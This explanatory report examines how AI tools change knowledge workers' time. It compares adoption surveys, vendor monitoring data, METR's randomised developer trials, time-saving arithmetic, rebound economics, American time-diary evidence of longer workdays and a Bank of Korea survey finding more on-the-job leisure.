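# How AI Tools Change Knowledge Workers' Time, Attention and Economic Position

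## What is claimed about AI and thinking time, and how it is measured

Knowledge workers, such as accountants, lawyers, programmers, managers and researchers, mainly produce information, analysis, text, code or decisions. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, many of them have started using AI tools, which are software that writes, codes, searches or analyses on request. These tools are built on large language models, systems that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. Some workers also run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own while the worker waits or does something else. Sellers say these tools save time for more valuable work. Critics say that time fills up again before workers can use it to think. Both sides cite figures, but these often measure quite different things.

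### How many people use AI at work

Only a minority of employees in the United States use AI regularly. In August 2026, 16% used it daily in their role, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page, which tracks adoption through random samples of employees. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reported shares of 13%, 28% and 50% six months earlier, from a survey of 23,717 people. Daily use in August varied by industry, from 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services to between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries Gallup follows. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate survey of 38,375 adults, in which 45% of workers used AI for their work at least monthly, a share between Gallup's weekly and yearly figures.

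Companies that monitor workers' computers publish much higher numbers. ActivTrak (2026), which sells monitoring software, counted 80% of employees as AI users in its records of 163,638 people at 1,111 organisations. Part of the gap arises because Gallup's respondents include people who rarely use a computer at work, while ActivTrak's records cover only computer users whose employers chose to monitor them. Limiting the sample to computer users raises the figure even when workers are surveyed rather than monitored. In a poll of 1,068 full-time workers in computer-based jobs, commissioned by Hubstaff, which also sells monitoring software, 79% said they used AI for work (EconoTimes, *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use*, 2026).

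The rest comes from what counts as use. Among ActivTrak's AI users, 57% spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or under 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. ActivTrak counts someone who opens a chatbot now and then as a user, but that person might well tell a pollster they use AI "a few times a year".

Many of the best-known figures on AI and working time come from companies that sell related products or services. ActivTrak and Hubstaff sell monitoring software, Microsoft sells workplace AI, and Gallup sells workplace consulting alongside its polls. These companies decide what to count and what to call it, though that does not make their numbers false.

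### The hopeful case and the worried case

Optimists argue that AI can free time for problems that need judgement by taking over some of the necessary but undemanding work that fills much of an ordinary office week, such as answering messages, finding documents and writing up meetings. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed workers at 66 large firms and found that the average participant spent 11.7 hours a week on email before getting an AI tool. Chief executives of technology companies go further and predict, in Fortune's (2026) summary, that AI will turn workers into "superhumans" and make work optional. Some users report more modest gains. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report*, 66% of the AI users surveyed said that AI had let them spend more time on high-value work, and 58% said they were producing work they could not have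 produced a year before.

This argument requires both that routine work takes less time and that workers spend the time saved on harder work. Even good evidence that routine work takes less time does not show how workers spend the time they save.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who coined the term "deep work", is the writer most closely associated with worries about AI and thinking time. In a passage from his book reproduced in Notre Dame Magazine's *What I'm Reading*, he defines deep work as professional activity "performed in a state of distraction-free concentration" that stretches a person's mental abilities to their limit. It creates value, builds skill and is hard for others to copy. Its opposite is shallow work, which is undemanding and could be done by almost anyone.

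Newport's argument about AI rests on the history of email. He told Pressman (2021), in *Can we really banish email from the workplace?*, that IBM planned an internal email system in the 1980s and sized it by measuring the voicemail, memos and notes that employees already exchanged. The planners assumed that employees would move those messages to email. Within the first week, the system carried five to six times the predicted traffic. No manager had ordered the increase, and it came too quickly for anyone to have planned it. People sent more messages because each one was easier to send, and offices slid into what Newport calls the "hyperactive hive mind", in which colleagues settle everything through unscheduled messages and have to keep watching their inboxes.

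In 2026 Newport argued in *Why Hasn’t AI Made Work Easier?* that AI may be repeating the pattern, this time with small self-contained tasks in place of messages. Workers bounce ideas off chatbots, repeatedly polish text, and generate drafts of memos and slides that are often too sloppy to use. Each task goes faster and the day feels productive, but the demanding work doesn't progress. He relied on ActivTrak's finding that AI users' focus time fell by 9%, and on a remark by the Berkeley professor Aruna Ranganathan that AI makes additional tasks feel easy. He presented this as a fear and conceded that the cause was "not quite clear".

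Whether AI repeats the email story depends on the total time spent on an activity, which is the number of items multiplied by the time each one takes. If AI cuts the time per item by 31%, the number of items has to grow by about 45% before total time returns to its starting level. If workers send five times as many emails as they sent memos, each email has to take a fifth as long as a memo for total time to stay the same. When people do more of something because each item takes less time, economists call the extra work a rebound. Activities such as preparing slides, which can always be improved further, are more prone to rebound than those where nobody wants more of the product.

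In the experiment by Dillon and colleagues, workers with the AI tool spent less time on email and replied to about as many conversations as before. This is early evidence against a quick rebound, in which a person uses the time saved on email to send more replies. The evidence is weaker for a whole office, because the median participant had only one close coworker with the same tool, and the amount of email a person receives depends on what everybody else sends.

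### Three claims that need separate tests

The complaint that AI erodes deep thought contains three claims:

- People have less time available for demanding work, because other tasks take the hours.
- The time is more broken up. The weekly total may be the same, but it comes in shorter stretches.
- People think less within the time, because they leave the reasoning to the AI tool.

Any one of these can be true without the others. Suppose an analyst used to have ten hours a week to build a forecast. If she now gets those hours in thirty twenty-minute pieces, between checks on an AI agent, her time is more fragmented, but she has as much of it. If meetings about AI projects leave her six hours on one quiet day, she has less time but may think as hard as ever. If she keeps ten undisturbed hours but accepts an AI tool's forecast after a glance, she thinks less about it, yet records of her calendar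 and computer use could look the same as before.

Newport's definition of deep work relates to more than one of these claims, since it requires both freedom from distraction and mental strain. A computer can record a lack of interruptions but not mental strain.

A fall in deep work may not be a loss. A software developer who commented under Newport's essay reported doing less of it "simply because I no longer have to", and said that tasks that once took a week now took an hour, with similar or better results. ActivTrak similarly suggests that its figures may reflect AI taking over mental effort that used to require focus time. One anonymous comment and one vendor's guess are weak evidence, but a drop in focus time could mean either that people no longer get round to hard thinking or that some of it has become unnecessary.

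### What surveys, monitoring data and time diaries can show

Researchers have four main kinds of evidence on these claims: self-report surveys, monitoring data, time diaries and randomised experiments.

Surveys reach people in every kind of job, and they can cover experiences that leave no trace on a computer, such as mental effort. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reported that frequent users say they have spent less time searching and writing since they began using AI, while most report no change in mental effort. But such questions ask respondents to compare their work now with work without AI, which they have to remember or imagine. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, warns that software developers' estimates of their own speedup can be quite unreliable. Answers also depend on how respondents interpret the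 wording. When Microsoft's respondents report more "high-value work", each of them has decided what counts as high-value.

Careful survey questions make clear what workers are estimating. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea. They asked for total weekly hours and then for hours actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. Respondents picked their main tasks from a list matched to their occupation and estimated how much the time spent on each had changed. They also rated their current output against a baseline of 100 for their output before AI. Asking about time and output separately distinguishes finishing sooner from producing more, which a single question about productivity would combine.

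Monitoring data do not rely on workers' memory. Software on a worker's device logs which applications are in use and when they switch between them, and ActivTrak's records cover more than 443 million hours. The company uses such logs to calculate focus time, which it defines as work on a single task without interruptions, shifts of attention or collaboration. The total leaves out time spent working on paper, such as marking up a printed contract, and may include time when a document is open but the worker's mind is elsewhere.

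Definitions also differ so much that similar-sounding measures are not comparable. Dillon and colleagues report "concentration time", which is any stretch of at least 30 minutes in the regular workday without activity in Outlook, Microsoft's email program. Time spent in video meetings or chat can therefore count as concentration. The average participant already had 26 hours of concentration time a week before the AI tool arrived, whereas ActivTrak's average focus session lasts about 13 minutes. The rise in concentration time among regular users of the tool therefore does not contradict the fall in ActivTrak's focus time.

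In a time diary, participants write down what they did over a whole day, in order, often in slots of ten or fifteen minutes. Because the day always adds up to 24 hours, an extra hour of prompting has to displace something else, and the diary shows whether it was a meeting, reading, exercise or sleep. Diaries also cover work away from the screen and time at home. They miss brief switches and are poorly suited to recording two activities at once, which AI agents make common. Some developers in METR's study found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something unrelated while the agent was running. METR still counts time-use studies among the promising methods.

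### Selection, and what randomised experiments do about it

Comparing people who use AI with people who do not is the easiest analysis to run on a survey or a set of logs, but it misleads when the two groups already differed before anyone adopted the tool. If the busiest people adopt AI first, users will have more messages and fewer quiet stretches than non-users even if the tool has no effect.

There is good reason to think this happens. Among workers alike in occupation, industry, education and other respects, Suh and Oh found that those who worked ten more hours a week were 2.3 percentage points more likely to use AI, and those one step higher on their measure of work motivation were 6 points more likely. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, found that AI users in the United States are more likely to hold good jobs already. ActivTrak says that high-performing employees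 are the ones adopting AI. The resulting bias can run in either direction, because long hours among adopters make AI look like a cause of overload, while strong motivation makes it look like a cause of productivity.

Following the same people over time removes part of the problem. ActivTrak compared 10,584 users in the 180 days before and after they adopted AI, so an industrious person is compared with their own earlier behavior. This kind of tracking shows what changed, and Newport thought it did so clearly, but it does not show why. A worker who starts using a chatbot in the week a large project arrives will send more email afterwards whether or not the chatbot contributed.

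Researchers can deal with this problem by assigning the tool at random. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Dillon and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, gave about half of 7,137 workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside the company's email, meeting and document programs. They then used six months of usage logs to compare the two groups. Workers with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. But many of them hardly used the tool, and on average they used it in only 41% of weeks. To estimate the effect of regular use, the researchers essentially divided the 1.3 hours by the share of workers who became regular users because they had access, roughly 36%, which gave 3.6 hours. This estimate assumes that access saved occasional users no time, and it is too high if they did save some.

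The experiment establishes the causal effect of one tool in its first year, at large firms keen to try it, so its results cannot be assumed to hold for the agents of 2026.

Newer experiments have run into a different obstacle, which is developers' reluctance to work without AI. In August 2025 METR began a study in which 57 experienced open-source developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the refusals. The study therefore lost many of the people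 and tasks that AI was expected to help most, and METR concluded that its estimate of the time saved was probably too low. Randomising by developer instead of by task, so that each person works either always or never with AI, would prevent developers from holding back selected tasks, but METR expects that even more would refuse to join.

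## How much working time AI tools save

An AI tool can draft a memo in seconds, but someone still has to explain what the memo is for, wait for the draft, read it and sometimes start again. The time saved is what remains of the old time after subtracting these steps:

*Time saved = old time − (prompting + idle waiting + checking + chance of failure × time to redo)*

Suppose an analyst takes 60 minutes to write a memo without AI. With an AI tool, she spends 5 minutes on the prompt, 5 minutes waiting and 15 minutes checking the draft. If the draft is unusable, she writes the memo herself, which takes 50 minutes instead of 60 because she has already worked out what it should cover. If 25% of drafts are unusable, rewriting adds an average of 12.5 minutes per memo, so each memo takes an average of 37.5 minutes and she saves 22.5. If 60% are unusable, rewriting adds an average of 30 minutes and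 she saves only 5. Above 70%, she would be faster without the tool.

The 22.5 minutes is an average. A good draft saves her 35 minutes, while a failed one adds 15. If she judges the tool only by the drafts that worked, she will think it saves 35 minutes a memo, which is seven times the actual average when 60% of drafts fail.

Waiting for the tool reduces her time saving only if she is idle. If she answers email while it runs, her saving at the 25% failure rate rises to 27.5 minutes. Cutting her checking to 5 minutes would appear to save another ten minutes, but more bad drafts would reach her colleagues, and the formula doesn't count their time.

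Outright failure may now be fairly rare. In a 2026 survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid only 5%. At a 5% failure rate, the analyst would save 32.5 minutes. Yet they reported saving time on only 37% of the tasks where AI helped with part of the work, and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it. Prompting and checking can take up the time saved even when the output is good, and some people may use AI to get better results rather than faster ones.

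### What workers say they save

Three large American surveys from 2026 included questions about time. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, published in August, reports results from a March household survey. About 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks, and 70% of those had used it in the previous week. The Bureau asked these recent users how many more hours their work would have taken without AI. A quarter said less than an hour, 31% said one to two hours, 15% said three to four and another 15% said more than four. Another 10% said AI had saved them no time, and 3% said it had made their work take longer. The median reported saving was therefore between one and two hours.

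News coverage can make such a result sound bigger. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reported that about a third of workers who use AI on the job say it cuts the time for their assignments by one to two hours. A reader could take this to mean one to two hours per assignment, but the Bureau had asked about a person's work as a whole. The figure also covers only people who had used AI in the previous week, not everyone who uses it on the job.

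The Census question resembles one that the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming had used in November 2024, which the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* prints in full. They reminded respondents of their working hours from the week before, asked them to imagine that week without generative AI, and then asked how many more hours they would have needed to do the same amount of work. This wording has an advantage over asking how much time AI saves, because the hours worked already include prompting, checking and redoing, so an accurate answer is a net saving. The economists calculated that users saved an average of 5.4% of their working hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week.

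The Northeastern University survey by Lazer and colleagues, published in November 2026, found that AI saves some workers much more time than others. Of its 38,375 respondents, 20,275 were workers. The researchers counted as users only those who use AI for work at least monthly, which excluded another 10% who had tried it only once or twice. A third of all workers were users who said AI saved them at least an hour a week. Only 9% said it saved them eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

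An average would describe hardly anyone in this sample. Two thirds of workers did not report saving an hour or more, while the top 9% would add about 43 minutes a week to the average for all workers even if each of them saved exactly eight hours. The distribution is even more uneven when Lazer and colleagues value each hour by household income. The 10% of workers whose saved time is worth most account for 68% of the total value.

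Savings rise with education, largely because use does. Among workers with a graduate degree, 74% use AI at least monthly and 59% save at least an hour a week. Among high school graduates, the shares are 30% and 20%. That means about 80% of users with a graduate degree save at least an hour a week, compared with about 67% of users who finished their education at high school, a much smaller gap than the one among all workers. Savings also vary widely by industry. In information and technology, 74% of workers report saving at least an hour a week, compared with 54% in banking and finance, 50% in professional services, 26% in health care and social assistance, and 20% in hospitality and services.

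The Northeastern and Census results are hard to reconcile. If 55% of workers use AI, 70% of them used it last week and 15% of those saved more than four hours, then roughly 6% of all workers saved more than four hours. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% saved at least twice as much. Some of the difference may be real growth between March and the summer, when the Northeastern survey took place. But the Northeastern researchers also recruited respondents from online panels, not a random sample. They used quotas and weights to match the population on age, gender, education, race and type of area. Weighting cannot correct the result if people who join online panels are keener on AI than others of the same age and education.

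Gallup's survey of how employees spend their time, also from November, suggests which activities the savings come from. The frequent AI users in Kemp's report say they spend less time searching and writing, but they mostly see no change in collaboration. Using AI to draft a meeting agenda, for example, does not shorten the meeting. Searching for information and writing were also among the most common uses in the Census survey, at 37% and 32% of workers. Savings on these tasks fit the formula, since a worker can often check a search result or a routine message quickly.

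### Why estimates range from minutes to a full day a week

Savings are much larger in surveys by companies that sell AI or advice about it. *AI boosts productivity by the equivalent of one workday per week* (LSE, 2025) describes a survey by the London School of Economics and the consulting firm Protiviti. *OpenAI Says AI Is Saving Workers an Hour a Day* (Allwork.Space, 2025) covers OpenAI's survey of workers at 100 organisations about its own products. The highest figure is in *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), which the workplace AI company Glean hosts on its website. *Most employees using AI are saving less than half a workday* (EMARKETER) reports smaller savings, from a survey by Section, a company that trains employees to use AI.

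| Survey | People counted | Reported saving per week |
|---|---|---|
| Bick, Blandin and Deming, November 2024 | All US workers, including non-users | 1.4% of hours, or about 34 minutes in 40 hours |
| The same survey | Workers who used AI in the previous week | 2.2 hours in 40 |
| U.S. Census Bureau, March 2026 | Workers who used AI in the previous week | 1 to 2 hours for the middle respondent |
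| Section, autumn 2025, in EMARKETER | AI users among 5,000 knowledge workers | 4 hours or less for 68% |
| OpenAI, 2025, in Allwork.Space | 9,000 workers at 100 organisations | 40 to 60 minutes a day, or 3.3 to 5 hours |
| LSE and Protiviti, 2025 | AI users in a survey of nearly 3,000 workers and 240 executives | 7.5 hours |
| Hinds and colleagues, 2026 | AI users among 6,000 digital workers | 11 hours |

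Much of the range comes from who is counted. The first two rows of the table use the same answers to the same question, but including non-users cuts the saving from 2.2 hours to 34 minutes. Occupation has a similar effect. Anders Humlum, a University of Chicago economist who co-wrote a Danish study of AI at work, said in remarks reprinted by Futurism that AI speeds up tasks such as coding and marketing copy but saves much less time across a broad range of occupations. A survey of people who work on computers at companies that have already bought AI tools will therefore give a high figure, even if every answer is accurate.

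Estimates of time saved also depend on whether respondents subtract the time they spend on the AI tool. The Work AI Institute, which ran the survey with the 11-hour figure, found that the same workers spent 6.4 hours a week supplying context, checking outputs, rerunning prompts and fixing mistakes. Their net saving was 11 hours if they had already subtracted that time, and 4.6 hours if they had not. The lower figure would move the result from the top of the table to the level of OpenAI's survey.

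Even a worker who subtracts all the time she spends checking AI output may leave out the time other people spend checking it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but the time spent reviewing code had grown several times faster than their output. A survey of the people who write the code would leave out most of this added review time.

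Sponsors can have an interest in high or low estimates of time saved. OpenAI benefits when its tools appear to save a lot of time. A training company can benefit from low savings too, because they suggest that employees need lessons. In the LSE survey, trained users reported saving 11 hours a week and untrained users 5, and LSE described the trained workers as twice as productive, which doesn't follow from those figures. If two workers save 11 and 5 hours on the same 40 hours of work, they finish in 29 and 35 hours, so the faster one is about 21% more productive. Lazer and colleagues also found that users with formal employer training were more likely to save at least an hour a week (83% compared with 67%). Neither comparison shows how much the training contributed, since employers may train the people whose jobs suit AI best.

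### Why workers may misjudge their own speed

Most people who answer these surveys have no record to check their estimates against. METR tested how accurate such estimates are in a randomised trial in early 2025, before its study of 57 developers. For the trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years.

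Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then flipped a virtual coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and recorded the time spent on each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

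Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. At these averages, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the developer would believe it took 48. Outside experts made even less accurate predictions, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

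The developers generally judged time reasonably well. The slowdown was measured from their own records of how long each task took, and their forecasts of which tasks would take longest were reasonable, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They went wrong when they compared the task they had just done with a version of it that they had not done. The Census Bureau and the St. Louis Fed economists asked people to make the same comparison.

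Screen recordings showed that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information when they used AI. They spent some of the difference writing prompts. They also spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output, and they were idle for somewhat longer. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Some developers told Becker and colleagues that working with AI took less effort. Easier work may well feel faster, which would explain part of the gap, but the researchers could not establish how much developers were trading speed for ease.

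The trial's conditions put AI at a disadvantage. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the developers already knew them very well. The developers slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues said their results were compatible with large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Subtracting 39 percentage points from every survey answer would also be wrong. The trial tested 16 programmers with the tools of early 2025, and an accountant who drafts the same letter every week may have a much better idea of how long it used to take.

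People can also misreport savings because they interpret the question differently. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how AI changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the change in value were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR attributes this difference to people using AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. She can truthfully report working ten times as fast, but if she would never have built the dashboard without AI, she spent an hour on it without saving any time.

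METR worded its survey questions carefully, but the answers did not settle how large the change in value was. Among other things, METR asked how long the same value would have taken to produce without AI, and what fraction of it the person would have produced. The answers should have been roughly equivalent, but they differed noticeably. Seven respondents put the change at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. The respondents were also far from a random sample, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been more accurate than everyone else, or the earlier result may have made them too sceptical.

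### What changed as the tools improved

METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, suggests that the slowdown did not last. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, METR estimated that AI cut time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so the results are also compatible with no effect. The new group worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

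The true savings could be much larger than those measured, because developers held back some tasks. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty by hand, in case he was randomly assigned to do it without AI. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%, and one twenty-hour task that it cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to about 19. If the developer withholds the long task, the researchers measure a saving of only 5%. METR thought such choices affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but those developers probably include the ones who rely on AI most.

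The saving can also look too small when developers work on something else while an agent runs, because they may record the agent's whole running time as time they spent on its task. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work, such as the amount of documentation or tests, differed depending on whether they could use AI, so the recorded times do not always compare equivalent work. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

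The technical workers in METR's survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiplier of 2.5 by March 2027. These estimates have the same weaknesses as other self-reports, and respondents had to recall the 2025 figure a year later.

Because people refuse to work without AI, METR has started comparing newer AI with older AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026), a pilot study, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for training an AI model run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Because the task was fixed, participants could not withhold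 the jobs that suited AI best, and counting only active human time avoids the problem of parallel agents. The comparison cannot show how much time either model saves over working without AI, but it shows that a better model can nearly halve the human time needed for a demanding technical task, at least for one that suits AI as well as optimising code does.

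## Whether saved time becomes output, longer hours or leisure

A worker who saves an hour can produce more, go home earlier or take on-the-job leisure, which is paid working time spent resting or on private matters. She may also end up working longer than before if being faster brings in enough extra work. Economic theory allows all of these outcomes, and the findings of the three most detailed studies differ.

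### Why theory gives no single answer

Suppose a freelance translator charges $100 per document and needs two hours for each, so she earns $50 an hour. An AI tool cuts the time to 1.6 hours, which raises her earnings to $62.50 an hour. Taking an hour off now costs her $62.50 instead of $50, which gives her a reason to work more (the substitution effect). But she can also earn her old $2,000 a week in 32 hours instead of 40, and being better off may make her want more free time (the income effect). She might cut back to 36 hours and earn $2,250 if the income effect is stronger, or work 44 hours if the substitution effect is stronger.

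A salaried employee, by contrast, earns no more for finishing a report early or working an extra hour, at least until her next pay rise or promotion. Whether she keeps the time she saves depends mainly on how much work her employer gives her. She has some slack if her workload stays the same, but if her manager notices and assigns her another report, the firm gets more output.

The translator's higher earnings may not last either. Once all her competitors have the same tool, they can undercut her until the price of a document falls to $80. She then earns $50 an hour again, both effects disappear, and her clients get the whole benefit. Her hours then depend on how many more documents clients order at the lower price.

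### When faster work creates more work

The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. A 1% price cut raises the quantity they want by about 0.5% if ε is 0.5, and by about 1.5% if ε is 1.5. Elasticity and output per hour, A, together give a simple formula for the rebound.

Set A, the price and the quantity sold at 1 before AI arrives, and assume that wages stay the same and labour is the only cost. When output per hour rises to A, the cost of each unit falls to 1/A. If the price falls equally far, buyers want A^ε units. Producing them takes that quantity divided by output per hour:

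*Hours = A^ε ÷ A = A^(ε−1)*

Hours fall if ε is below 1, rise if it is above 1 and stay the same if it is exactly 1. The table shows the change in hours when AI raises output per hour by 25%. In the middle column, sellers keep about half of the saving, so the price falls by about 11% instead of 20%.

| Price elasticity (ε) | Buyers get the whole saving | Buyers get about half | Buyers get none |
|---|---|---|---|
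| 0.5 | −11% | −15% | −20% |
| 1 | 0% | −11% | −20% |
| 1.5 | +12% | −5% | −20% |
| 2 | +25% | 0% | −20% |

The rebound therefore depends on lower costs reaching the buyer. If a law firm drafts 25% more contracts per hour but charges the same fee for each, its clients have no reason to order more, and drafting hours fall by 20% no matter how price-sensitive the clients are. The rebound is also weaker when labour is only part of the cost. If labour makes up half, a 25% gain in output per hour cuts the price by only 10%, and hours fall by about 6% even with an elasticity of 1.5.

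Much knowledge work has no price because it is done for a colleague or a manager. A manager who wants a set of slides doesn't pay for them, but he has to wait and use up some goodwill. If the slides take an hour instead of a day, he may ask for them more often, but only if he knows they take an hour. An employee who doesn't mention her AI tool therefore prevents the rebound in demand, as does the law firm that doesn't lower its fee.

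The formula gives the total hours all workers spend on a product, not the hours each person works. A 12% rise could mean that everyone works 12% longer, or that employers hire 12% more people and nobody's hours change. Researchers have to measure individual workers' hours directly to find out how they change.

### Longer workdays in American time diaries

The main evidence for longer hours comes from Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, who combine a model of employers and workers with two decades of American time diaries. They adapted the model from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In it, an employer cannot see how hard someone works, only what she produces, which also depends on luck. The employer therefore pays a fixed sum plus a share of her output. A larger share gives her more reason to work hard, but it also makes her income less predictable,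 and she dislikes risk. The best contract balances the two, and leads her to choose this much effort:

*Effort = γ ÷ (k × (1 + k × r × σ²))*

Here γ is how much an hour of effort produces, k is how quickly effort becomes unpleasant, r is how much she dislikes risk, and σ² is how much luck affects her measured output. Jiang and colleagues use the model to describe three ways in which AI can change working hours:

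- **Productivity.** If AI makes her effort more valuable, γ rises and she works more. If AI replaces her skills, γ falls and she works less.
- **Monitoring.** If AI helps the employer to tell effort from luck, σ² falls. The employer can then tie pay more closely to output, and she works more. When γ, k, r and σ² all start at 1, halving σ² raises effort by a third.
- **Bargaining power.** Workers with good alternatives can keep more of the gain, and they take some of it as free time. Workers without them get little of the gain and have no such reason to cut their hours.

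The basic model assumes that richer workers want no more leisure than poorer ones, so it leaves out the income effect. The researchers had to change that assumption to include bargaining power. In the revised model, better alternatives for workers shorten working time under reasonable conditions, but not always. The researchers also treat effort as hours worked, but the model would fit equally well if employees responded to better monitoring by working faster rather than longer.

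The diaries come from the American Time Use Survey, in which interviewers ask people how they spent the previous day. The main sample contains 124,385 people aged 16 to 65 from 2004 to 2023. It excludes the technology sector to focus on people who use AI rather than build it. Respondents averaged 35.2 hours of work and 55.3 hours of leisure a week.

To study ChatGPT, Jiang and colleagues compared work and leisure hours in 2022 and 2023. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how far AI could affect an occupation's tasks, and tested whether hours had changed more in the more exposed ones. In an occupation three quarters of the way up the ranking, weekly work rose by 3.75 hours and leisure fell by 3.85 hours relative to an occupation a quarter of the way up. Because these figures are relative, they would be the same if people in exposed jobs had worked no longer and everyone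 else had worked less.

The researchers then studied the full twenty years using a second exposure measure, based on comparing job descriptions with the text of AI patents. The same move up this ranking was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or 1.15 when they compared each occupation with itself over time. Leisure away from screens fell by about 0.9 hours a week. Roughly half an hour of that decline was in sleep, meals and personal care beyond a basic seven hours a day. Time spent on television, games and recreational computing hardly changed.

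Other results fit the three channels. Hours rose somewhat more with exposure to AI that complements a job than with exposure to AI in general. Among employees whose jobs can be done from home, those more exposed to AI monitoring worked about 2.2 hours a week longer after the pandemic began, while self-employed people, who have no employer to monitor them, showed no such increase. Bargaining power mattered too. The move up the ranking for complementary AI went with about two more hours of work a week in most of the labour market, but almost one hour less where employers had the most vacancies to fill.

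### Reasons to doubt the 3.75 hours

A difference of 3.75 hours a week is very large for 2023, because not everyone in an exposed occupation used AI. Suppose the share of people using AI at work was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones. This is generous, since Gallup found that only 32% of American employees used AI at least a few times a week even in August 2026. If only users worked longer, each would have had to add 12.5 hours a week to produce that average difference. The effect is easier to believe if non-users in exposed jobs also worked longer, perhaps because clients had started to expect faster service, but the diaries do not record who used AI.

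The estimate is also imprecise. It rests on 8,148 people who each described a single day, which the researchers multiplied by seven, and the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from just under one hour to about 6.6 hours. The data also cannot rule out that AI lengthens the week in occupations where people already work 45 hours or more. Jiang and colleagues concluded that it does so only in other occupations, but the long-hours group contained only 925 people, and its interval runs from about 19 fewer hours to 15 more.

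Something other than ChatGPT may have changed between the two years. The researchers controlled for changes that affected a whole industry or state, but not for those that affected one occupation nationwide. If accountants across the country had an unusually quiet 2022, their recovery would look like an effect of AI. The twenty-year results also link exposure to longer hours well before ChatGPT existed, so exposed occupations may have just continued an earlier trend.

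Diaries from later years offer a good test of whether AI caused the extra hours. If it did, the gap between occupations should have widened as more people used AI, but if 2023 was a recovery from an unusual year, the gap should have stopped growing.

### On-the-job leisure in South Korea

Suh and Oh reached almost the opposite conclusion from a Bank of Korea survey that asked about time and output separately. When surveyed in May and June 2025, 37.4% of respondents had used AI for work in the previous week. These users reported that AI had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of them had saved almost nothing, while a few had saved more than 20%. A single task accounted for around 70% of the typical user's savings.

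Suh and Oh found almost no correlation (0.008) between how much time AI users saved and how much their reported output increased. The two should rise together if people used the saved time to produce more. The share of work time that users spent on leisure had also risen by 1.3 percentage points. Suh and Oh concluded that workers mostly keep the gains for themselves by doing the same work with less effort, and that productivity statistics therefore miss much of the benefit.

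Job satisfaction ratings support this interpretation. Respondents rated how AI had changed their satisfaction on a scale from −5 to 5. Among people with the same change in output, those who had saved 10 percentage points more time rated the change 0.39 points higher. A 10% increase in output was associated with a rating only 0.07 points higher. People seem to value saved time whether or not they produce more.

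Suh and Oh attribute the result to the income effect, which they expect to be stronger than the substitution effect among salaried workers with fixed output targets. But these workers are not earning more. A simpler explanation is that they have the same amount of work and finish it sooner.

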